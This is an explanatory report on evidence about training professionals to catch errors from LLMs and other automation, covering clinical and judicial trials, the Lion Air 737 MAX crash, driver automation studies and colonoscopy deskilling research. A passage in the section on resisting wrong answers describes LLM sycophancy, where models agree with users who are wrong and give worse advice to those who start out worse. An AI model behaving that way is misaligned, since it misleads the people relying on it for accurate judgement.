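The trial shows that physicians can take a 20-hour course and remain vulnerable. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because nobody tested physicians without it. The trained physicians lost 14 points to the errors. If untrained physicians would have lost 25, the course prevented nearly half the damage. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 8, it made physicians more vulnerable. The trial therefore doesn't support the newsletter AI-Rx's conclusion that "The solution isn't better education." *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a third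 trial, but it lacks this comparison too, because all 72 of its physicians had AI training.

### Why an American trial can't stand in for the missing group

In Goh and colleagues' trial, access to GPT-4 raised US physicians' median score by only two points. Cusacovich and colleagues cautiously mention recent work suggesting that the benefits may be larger when physicians also have AI literacy training. However, the physicians in Goh's trial may not be a suitable untrained group for comparison.

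The contrast looks even greater when each group's gain is measured against the gap between its unaided score and the model's. The US physicians closed about an eighth of that gap, and the Pakistani physicians closed about 70%.

But the trials differed in more than the course. They took place in different countries and used different models, and the Pakistani physicians had 15 more minutes. Most importantly, physicians without a model scored 74% in the US trial and 42.6% in the Pakistani one, which left the Pakistani physicians far more room to improve. They may also have had more reason to defer to the model, and when a model is mostly right, physicians can make most of that improvement simply by deferring to it. In the Spanish consultation study, the physicians with the lowest unaided accuracy seemed to gain most from the assistant. A large gain in Pakistan is therefore unsurprising even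 if the course contributed nothing.

### A course and a chatbot at the same time

A much larger study, *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. In it, 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries took a multiple-choice test on diagnosis, treatment and patient counselling, watched a 1.5-hour online course, and then took a similar test. But they could use GPT-4 only in the second test.

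The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. Two things had changed between the tests, and the study covers only two of the four combinations needed to separate them:

| | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the course** | 56.9% | Not tested |
| **After the course** | Not tested | 77.6% |

The top right cell, for physicians with GPT-4 and no course, is the most important. If they would have scored 77%, the course added almost nothing, but if they would have scored 60%, the course accounts for most of the gain. The first possibility is quite plausible because a physician can give GPT-4 a multiple-choice test question with its options and copy the answer. The paper gives no score for GPT-4 alone.

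Qunaibi and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of the course. They didn't include a group that went without it because they expected few people to take two long tests with no teaching in return. They still consider it unlikely that GPT-4 alone explains the gain, since Goh's physicians had no guidance and improved little, but this again compares trials that differ in other ways.

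The share of physicians in the study who thought AI was more than 80% accurate in diagnosis and treatment planning also nearly tripled. They may have underrated the model before, or they may have become overconfident. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so they couldn't check whether the physicians who trusted GPT-4 more could still tell when it was wrong.

### The consultants who learned to prompt

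In an early experiment outside medicine, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to write prompts. GPT-4 helped with most of the tasks, but the researchers designed one business problem so that GPT-4 would give a convincing but wrong answer.

Ethan Mollick, a co-author, gives the results for that problem in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*. Consultants without AI got it right 84% of the time, compared with about 70% for those with GPT-4 alone and about 60% for those who had also seen the prompting overview.

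The overview therefore gave no protection and may have done harm. About half of the consultants worked on this problem, roughly 125 in each group, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could explain a 10-point gap between groups of that size. The overview taught people to get more out of GPT-4, which is a different skill from doubting its answers. Consultants who had just learned to write good prompts may have assumed that a good prompt would produce a reliable answer.

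MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports an average fall of 19 points for the two GPT-4 groups and concludes that finding the technology's limits takes skill and training. The only training in this experiment didn't help people find those limits, though the conclusion may still be true. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, so the direction of the effect now matters more than its size.

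### What happened when judges learned a specific tool

The largest trial that randomises training took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments and links its answers to the passages it found. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups:

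| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Specific to JudgeGPT |
| 180 | Yes | General technology and law |
| 182 | No | General technology and law |

The general course covered legal search, machine learning, and the limits and biases of AI, so it was close to AI literacy training. The tool-specific course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus assignments and a final project. Judges used JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and repeatedly practised checking its citations against the source.

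The tool-specific course greatly increased use of the tool. By week 40, judges who had taken it averaged nearly 60 logins and more than 200 prompts. Judges who had the same tool but took the general course averaged about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts.

The course also changed what judges asked for. They used JudgeGPT relatively more to improve and summarise text, and less to answer open legal questions unconnected to a particular law or precedent. The course had warned that models are especially prone to invent material when answering such questions. Choosing tasks the model does well improves safety separately from better checking, because more of the output is right before anyone checks it. This raises p in the accuracy formula.

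Because trained judges used the tool so much more, they could have asked more risky questions even if those made up a smaller share of their prompts. Suppose, using invented shares, that open questions made up 40% of prompts after the general course and 20% after the tool-specific one. A judge who wrote 50 prompts after the general course would then have asked 20 open questions, while one who wrote 200 after the tool-specific course would have asked 40.

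Districts with more judges who had both JudgeGPT and the tool-specific course resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the median district, where about 20% of judges were in that group, resolved 6.3% more cases than it would have with none. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. The analysis of court records can't separate the effect of the course from that of the tool, because it left out judges who had JudgeGPT with only the general course. It is also too early to know how many of the decisions higher courts will overturn.

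In blinded comparisons, a language model rated later judgments somewhat more highly when the judges had taken the tool-specific course. The combined choices of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's about 71% of the time. But nobody tested whether judges noticed wrong answers, and a well-written judgment can still rely on a case that doesn't support it.

### Did training help people resist wrong answers?

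*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) is the closest test of this question, though its participants were Estonian high school students. A randomly selected group received a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They followed 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce that share, but it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

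In the accuracy formula, f rose and c did not, which is the danger with general warnings. But a short text is weak training, and teenagers solving puzzles lack the knowledge that a lawyer or doctor can draw on.

More active teaching may work better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. Pupils in the workshop were taught how LLMs fail, and they practised predicting whether a prompt would work, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, the pupils in the study solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

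Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who didn't attend. When they used a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Their acceptance of good prompts was only slightly lower, so the workshop seems to have made them more selective and not just more suspicious. But timetables determined which classes attended, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

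Training may also improve the model's advice. LLMs tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, apparently because the model built on what they had told it. Training in prompts aimed at this problem reduced the copying of wrong rankings but did not eliminate it. A professional could therefore ask for the model's view before revealing a diagnosis or a legal theory.

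Only one of these randomised studies of errors and detection tested professionals on a task similar to checking AI output. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts each made about 80 judgements of whether an image was real or AI-generated. Training made them better at telling the two apart. This shows that professionals can learn to recognise AI-generated images, but recognising a wrong answer is a different task, because someone reading an LLM's advice already knows its source and needs to know whether it is true.

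Some of the gains researchers report are in self-ratings. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of how AI literacy affects persuasion, US adults who played the part of a model in training rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Self-ratings also rose, from 3.57 to 4.23, among the 139 medical students in *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*. Such ratings are a poor substitute for a test, since Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict how they used a chatbot or how well they did.

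*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of brief health lessons that measured intentions, which are a little closer to behaviour. The analysis included answers from 592 Australian adults. Those who watched an animation were less inclined to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems than those who saw a set of images (2.42 versus 2.69 out of 5). The trial did not measure what participants did when they next had a worrying symptom.

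### Should employers make a course compulsory?

Voluntary courses miss many people, who can still use chatbots when treating patients. Of the 1,665 eligible physicians who registered for Qunaibi's study, only 326 completed it, and they were probably keener on AI than the rest.

Skill in using a model also seems to vary in ways that ordinary qualifications don't predict. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) gave randomly chosen participants an LLM for studying a technical subject. How much they gained depended on how well they could draw out, filter and verify its answers. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict their gains. Anand recommends short training in these skills, which is reasonable, but the experiment randomised access to the LLM, not training, so it doesn't establish that a short course can teach them.

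A course can also teach rules that staff can follow without getting better at checking a model's output, such as which tools their employer permits and what patient data they may enter. Employers don't need a trial to justify teaching staff these rules.

The main argument against compulsory courses is that a certificate may lead professionals and their managers to overestimate how well those professionals can spot errors. The rising self-ratings and the consultants' results are consistent with this concern but don't prove it, because no study measured both confidence and the ability to catch errors in trained and untrained professionals. More trust in a model can also improve results, as it would have for the kidney specialists who left 93 wrong answers uncorrected despite correct advice from GPT-5.

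A compulsory course may also lead employers to count attendance. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian centre. Those who knew more about the legal rules were much more likely to follow procedure when using an AI warning system. So were nurses with governance training, but that link weakened once the researchers took legal knowledge into account. Training may work by giving nurses this knowledge, or knowledgeable nurses may be more likely to have had training. Either way, testing what staff know is more informative than recording their attendance.

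The length of the course affects the budget. At a hospital with 1,000 doctors, a 20-hour course would take 20,000 working hours, or about 11 years of full-time work for one doctor, while a 90-minute course would take 1,500 hours. No study shows that the longer course protects patients better.

On this evidence, an employer has good reason to require brief instruction in the tools its staff use, followed by a test in which some of the tools' answers are wrong, but not to reduce checking elsewhere because staff have taken a general AI course.

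### A trial that could settle the dispute

A useful trial would give every participant the same model and randomise only the training. One group would take a general AI literacy course, another a course on the specific tool, and a third an equally long course on an unrelated subject. Promising the third group an AI course afterwards would give them a reason to finish, which addresses the difficulty Qunaibi and colleagues foresaw. A fourth group could receive failure-exposure training.

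Participants would then work through cases with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. The cases without advice would show how well they did alone. Graders who didn't know which course anyone had taken would record how often participants rejected right advice (f), how often they corrected wrong advice (c), and how long they took. Participants would also state their confidence in each answer, so researchers could see whether confidence rose faster than accuracy.

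A trial should include a realistic proportion of wrong advice. Half the recommendations in Qazi's flawed set contained errors, and a physician who notices one error in a short test may start looking for others. Suppose the model is wrong in one case in ten and each doctor sees 60 cases with advice, six of them wrong. If answers from the same doctor are moderately alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the trial would need about 80 doctors per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in f from 0.10 to 0.15. It would need fewer to detect a rise in c from 0.40 to 0.55.

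Each doctor would need about ten hours for these cases alone, at the pace of about ten minutes a case in Qazi's access trial. Researchers would have to spread the sessions over several weeks, with a second round perhaps six months later to see whether the effect lasts. Planting errors in real patients' care would be unethical, but researchers could audit a sample of participants' ordinary AI-assisted work for mistakes they missed.

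If the general course raised c and left f unchanged, the case for making it compulsory would be strong. If it raised both, its net benefit would depend on the model's accuracy and which errors did more harm. If only confidence rose, employers would do better to spend the time on something else.

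## What have aviation and driving learned about training people to supervise automation?

People supervise automation better after practising with a system that sometimes fails. The experiments showing this are small, and the benefit seems limited to the kinds of failure people practised. Airlines build this practice into every pilot's training, whereas many drivers get little more than an owner's manual. Nobody appears to have tested the approach on professionals who check a language model's output, but the evidence gives some idea of which parts would transfer.

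### How airlines train pilots

An airline pilot needs a licence and a type rating, which is a qualification to fly one type of aircraft or a group of closely related ones. The pilot studies how the aircraft's systems work, including what the autopilot does in each of its modes, and then trains in a simulator that reproduces the cockpit. The instructor can make an engine, a sensor or the autopilot fail without warning. Some emergencies leave no time to read a checklist, so pilots memorise the first steps of the response and use the checklist for the rest.

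Airline pilots then return to the simulator, usually once or twice a year, to practise handling failures and pass another test. They also do some flying by hand in these sessions, a skill they can lose when the autopilot does most of the flying.

Airlines also teach the two pilots to check each other. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport accident investigator, quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on how to do this. Under this guidance, one pilot is always flying and the other is always monitoring. The pilot flying stays engaged even when the autopilot is on, and hands over control before doing anything distracting. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary.

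### A function missing from the manual

KNKT was investigating Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. All 189 people on board died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737*, a page from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator.

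The MAX has larger engines than the previous version of the 737. Boeing found that they would probably affect how the aircraft handled at a high "angle of attack", when the wings meet the oncoming air at a steep angle. So it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. According to KNKT, one of its purposes was to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

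On flight 610, the failure developed in this order:

1. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it badly. A stall warning began just after take-off and continued, alongside warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.
2. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down.
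3. The captain pulled back on the control column and used the electric trim switch, which moves the tail the other way. But the switch also reset MCAS, which could activate again five seconds later, and it did so repeatedly.
4. The captain handed control to the first officer without telling him how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little and had to pull harder and harder, eventually with a force of 103 pounds, but the aircraft kept descending.

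MCAS appeared in neither the pilots' manuals nor their training. Boeing had a procedure for when the tail moves without the pilots' command, which involves switching off the electric trim, but the course for pilots moving to the MAX did not revisit it.

A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. They also had help from a third pilot, travelling off duty in the cockpit, who warned them that the aircraft was diving. KNKT believes that knowing about MCAS would have given the crew of flight 610 a better chance.

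The earlier captain's log entry listed the disagreeing instruments but left out the stall warning and the tail movement. Engineers therefore had too little information to find the fault, and the crew of flight 610 had no written warning of the problems they would face.

Some of the crew's difficulties were already in their training records. The first officer took about four minutes to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, although he should have known its first steps by heart. Instructors had noted his trouble with checklists and with handling the aircraft, and had said that the captain's teamwork needed to improve. World of Aviation quotes the report's conclusion that these weaknesses had appeared in training and then "reappeared during the accident flight". Lion Air's policy was to give pilots with such weaknesses extra briefings or rehearsals, which evidently had not worked. Finding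 a weakness in training improves safety only if the employer then confirms that the pilot has overcome it.

### What better training could not have fixed

Much of the danger lay in the design:

- MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, so one bad sensor could trigger it.
- The aircraft should have warned the crew that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen.
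- Pulling back on the control column normally stops the electric trim from pushing the nose down, but this did not work against MCAS. Experience in older 737s could therefore mislead a pilot.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The captain of flight 610 pulled back in under two seconds, but it took him 10 seconds to use the trim switch the first time and eight the second.
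- During development, Boeing raised the furthest that MCAS could move the tail to 2.5 degrees. Its simulator tests of an unwanted activation covered only 0.6 degrees, and it never tested repeated activations.

After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that pointed pilots to the procedure for switching off the electric trim. Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed all 157 people on board, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records. Ethiopia's preliminary report found that the crew had switched off the electric trim but could not then turn the trim wheel by hand. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training for pilots and new software that compared both sensors.

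Training cannot replace information that the system withholds. A hospital has a milder version of this problem if its AI scribe keeps no recording.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) ran the experiment that researchers most often cite in favour of failure-exposure training. In it, 24 people supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of a decision aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All the participants knew that the aid could be wrong, but only half of them saw it make wrong diagnoses during training.

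The simulation let the researchers measure checking directly. Participants had to click on a reading, such as a tank level, to see it, so the computer recorded which relevant readings they had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones significantly more thoroughly than those who had only been warned about them. But not everyone who had this training checked fully, and some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, usually those who checked least. The reported benefit was more checking, which is weaker evidence that the training works than fewer wrong repairs would have been.

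A follow-up published the same year, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested whether the benefit extends to other kinds of failure. It used a similar simulation with 24 engineering students. The researchers later excluded one student. This time, the aid failed in training by giving no warning for two of the ten faults. In the test that followed, it missed two more faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

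| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with missed alarms made students much better at noticing the next one, but it did not help them catch wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues point out that in earlier work, people who practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm.

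The group that had only been warned caught up after missing one fault in the test. This suggests that exposing people to failures in training mostly teaches them earlier what they would otherwise learn on the job. Learning it earlier still matters a great deal if the first failure on the job could kill someone.

The best evidence on wrong advice comes from a larger experiment in 2010, reported in *Misuse of automation* by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. The 88 engineering students who took part learned to diagnose faults unaided and had to pass a test before working with an automated aid. Early in that work, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis. When it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 who had seen the earlier error followed the wrong advice (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses (20.4%). So few students followed it that the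 size of the benefit from seeing an early error is uncertain. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in a row beforehand made no significant difference.

Students in this experiment checked far more than those in the 2008 follow-up. Even among those who had never seen the aid fail, the ones who worked with it longest opened 92% of the relevant readings, compared with an average of 60% in the follow-up. The entry test may be part of the reason, since people who can diagnose a fault themselves know which readings to look at. But the software also differed, so this is only a guess.

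More checking doesn't always lead to better decisions. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned them straight afterwards, four of the five seemed not to have taken in the readings. A lawyer who opens a cited judgment and only skims it could make the same mistake, and an audit that recorded only whether the lawyer had opened it would miss this.

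The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices. This is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevented" means eliminated, because a few students still made errors after experiencing the same kind of failure. Choosing a tool that does less of the task may not help much either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found automation bias regardless of how much the aid did.

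These experiments tested students within hours or days of training, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts until the next annual course. They also did not measure how often participants rejected correct diagnoses, so we don't know whether failure exposure raises under-reliance (f in the accuracy formula) along with the share of wrong advice corrected (c).

### Teaching drivers what the car can't do

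Car makers explain the limits of their systems mainly in the owner's manual. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) argues that manuals are a poor way to learn those limits. Several experiments have compared manuals with active practice, mostly for cars that let the driver do something else until asked to take over.

*Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers* (Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues, 2018) compared training with a user manual, a fixed simulator and a virtual reality headset. Participants then drove in a more realistic simulator. The kind of training affected how well they took over from the automation, and they preferred the headset.

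*Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* compared a video with two kinds of virtual reality practice, one with more realistic controls. A control group received none of these. Training helped drivers with their first takeover, but only the more realistic practice improved the quality of their driving during it. After three takeovers, the other groups had caught up. Similarly, in the Berlin follow-up, experiencing one real failure had much the same effect as the training.

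Beggiato and colleagues (2015) followed drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control over about two months on real roads, and found that they tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. People who use a system that rarely fails get few reminders of its limitations, so they may need refresher training most.

Even people who know an automated system's limits may not act in time. Victor and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to supervise a highly reliable driving system on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed, although they were looking at the obstacle. The researchers had told some drivers about the system's limits and reminded some to watch the road, but neither measure eliminated the crashes. Many drivers seem to have expected the car to brake or steer until it was too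 late.

Two US crash investigations found related failures outside the laboratory. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot, which the driver has to supervise, steered into a motorway barrier in California, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2020) blamed the system's limitations and the driver's failure to respond, which was probably due to his playing a game on his phone. He had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same place before. He had already had the kind of experience that failure-exposure training tries to provide, but it did not keep his attention on the road.

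In the same month, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The person behind the wheel was paid to supervise the system but was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB (2019) also faulted the company. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which removed a second person who could have noticed when the first stopped watching. Its managers also rarely reviewed the video that would have shown whether drivers were watching the road.

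Little is public about how companies train the office staff who assist driverless cars remotely. California requires companies that test such cars to train these workers, but no published trial seems to compare training methods. The job is more like checking an LLM than driving is, because the worker answers a specific question from limited information. Useful practice would include cases where the car's question is misleading, for example because the car has mistaken a stopped school bus for a parked lorry.

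### Simulator studies with language models

Researchers have begun to put LLMs into simulated cockpits, but have mostly tested the software rather than the person who would supervise it.

*LeRAAT* (2025) connects an LLM to the flight simulator X-Plane. The model receives live flight and weather data, retrieves passages from aircraft manuals and displays advice in a window. The paper shows that the system works but includes no trial with pilots.

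*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested only eight pilots. They performed tasks in a virtual cockpit with a checklist alone, with extra guidance in a randomly chosen form, or with guidance adapted by an LLM. The LLM selected each instruction's format (text, sound or images) and level of detail. The content of the instructions came from a fixed script, so the experiment could not show whether pilots would notice wrong advice.

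The newest studies use no human supervisor. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives a language model the radio messages that a real pilot sent during a flight around San Francisco Bay and asks it to reply as the controller. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) has language models carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and compares their actions with the aircraft's handbook. The models sometimes left out steps, and the omitted steps could vary from run to run. They also followed general aviation knowledge where the specific aircraft required something else.

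These results can still inform training because they identify errors worth practising how to catch. A model that uses general knowledge instead of the aircraft's own procedure makes the same kind of mistake as one that quotes a national guideline where a hospital has a stricter rule. Omissions are harder to catch, as they are in an AI scribe's notes. A pilot who runs the same request twice and gets two lists that look complete can't assume that either includes every step.

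There seems to be no published simulator trial of whether training helps pilots, controllers or drivers catch an LLM's errors.

### Why an LLM is not like another aircraft type

An autopilot has a limited set of modes, so its manual can describe how each one behaves and what to do when it fails. An LLM accepts almost any request, and nobody can list all the ways its answer might be wrong. Learning how the model works doesn't solve this. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow an AI system's reasoning unless the system also explained itself. But even with an explanation, people may accept a right answer without noticing that the explanation is faulty, as the experiment with radiologists showed.

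An LLM also gives no dependable signal that a person needs to step in. Much driver training teaches people to respond when the car signals them to take over, but a wrong answer from an LLM usually looks the same as a right one. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, recommends that AI tools indicate when their confidence is too low. That would help if the stated confidence were accurate, so users would need to test it before relying on it.

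A vendor may also update an LLM overnight without changing what users see on screen, whereas an airline knows which version of an aircraft it operates. Flight Safety Foundation therefore calls for version control, monitoring and fresh validation after significant changes. Boeing did not describe MCAS to pilots, so they had no chance to learn about it. LLM users may similarly not know how a tool's errors have changed after an update, and the vendor may not know either.

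The lack of a simulator is easier to overcome. Text work doesn't require a physical simulator, and an employer can build realistic exercises from old cases with the names removed. These exercises leave out the pressure of real work, so clinicians who use an LLM during consultations would also need some practice with actors playing patients.

### Which parts of pilot training carry over

The table sets out what these differences imply. It is inference, because no study has tested this kind of programme on LLM users.

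| Part of pilot training | Equivalent for an LLM | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Type rating | Training and a test on one tool in one task | Partly, because the list of known errors is incomplete and may go out of date |
| Simulated failures | Old cases with several kinds of planted error | Yes, probably the most useful part |
| Steps learned by heart | A few details that users always check against the source | Yes, where the same details matter in most cases |
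| Diagnosing a failure by checklist | A procedure for working out why the model was wrong | Mostly not, because users can't see the cause |
| A monitoring pilot | A colleague with time and access to the source | Yes, but only for high-risk work, because of the cost |
| Regular retesting | Tests at intervals and after major updates | Yes, though nobody knows the right interval |
| Reports of faults | A shared record of errors that users have caught | Yes, if reporting is quick and the employer acts on it |

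Planted errors are necessary because people learn slowly from ordinary use. If a tool is wrong in one case in 20, more than a third of users will see no errors in their first 20 cases. They will have learned that the tool is reliable, which is mostly true but doesn't prepare them well for its errors.

The exercises also need to cover different kinds of error, since the students in Berlin improved only on the kind they had practised. A doctor who has learned to spot false statements in an AI scribe's notes may be no better at noticing a missing symptom. A reasonable set of exercises for a scribe would include both, along with statements that the software attributed to the wrong speaker. It should also contain plenty of correct notes, so that instructors can see whether doctors have started to reject them.

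A second LLM cannot take the place of the monitoring pilot. Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI, which says that AI "cannot be a copilot" and cannot be part of crew resource management, aviation's term for how a crew shares work and information. The FAA's main concern is that software can't be accountable for a flight. A second model may also make the same mistake as the first. Halldale adds that neither the roadmap nor its European counterpart covered training in detail. ECA and IFALPA, which represent European and international pilots, have since asked for training that supports calibrated trust and preserves pilots' core skills.

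Retraining everyone after every update would be impractical. The employer or vendor could instead keep a bank of test cases with known answers, run them through each new version, and retrain staff when the pattern of errors changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, a tester would need about 430 cases for each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same cases. Since an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, the tester should also run each case more than once.

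Boeing argued that pilots did not need simulator training for the 737 MAX because it flew like the aircraft they already knew. A language model vendor may similarly say that an update is too small to affect users. An employer with its own test bank could check that claim before staff relied on the new version.

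## Does relying on the model wear away the skill needed to check it?

Relying on a model can stop people from learning a skill. Whether experts lose skills they already have is much less certain, because no published study seems to have followed experienced professionals through months of LLM use and then tested them without it. The best evidence on experts comes from studies of colonoscopy software and cockpit automation, neither of which uses a language model.

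People use "deskilling" for at least three claims, which call for different remedies:

- Experts lose an ability they once had.
- Novices never acquire it, which some writers call "never-skilling".
- People keep the ability but stop using it while the system is on.

Lost skill would matter even with a very accurate model. In the earlier example, where the model is right 95% of the time, suppose lost skill lowers the professional's h from 0.5 to 0.3 and c from 0.4 to 0.2. Accuracy then falls from 92.25% to 89.35%. About two-thirds of that fall comes from the lower h, because a professional who rejects good advice is less able to find the right answer alone.

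### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did many examinations without it. In these unaided examinations, the detection rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), down from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged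 almost 28 years of experience.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). These are uncommon, so the study could easily have missed a small fall.

Something other than the software may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors more tired or hurried. The real increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. The later patients were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. No adjustment could remove the effect of the season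 or of other changes at the centres, and the study had no comparison centre that went without AI over the same winter.

Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that a fall in detection rates in several centres and among most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". They also found that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates. But chance alone tends to produce that pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three. Individual results are not very informative either, because the average endoscopist did only about 42 examinations before the change and 34 after it.

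### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

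| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was on. Their later detection rate of 36.3% mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations, rather than a lasting gain. The three doctors with the highest rates at the start did most of the later examinations. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to about 35.8%. Neither group showed a significant loss.

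Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied much on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so its results would not show a loss confined to smaller ones. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura's team in which unaided detection did not decline, though the doctors' growing experience may have masked a loss.

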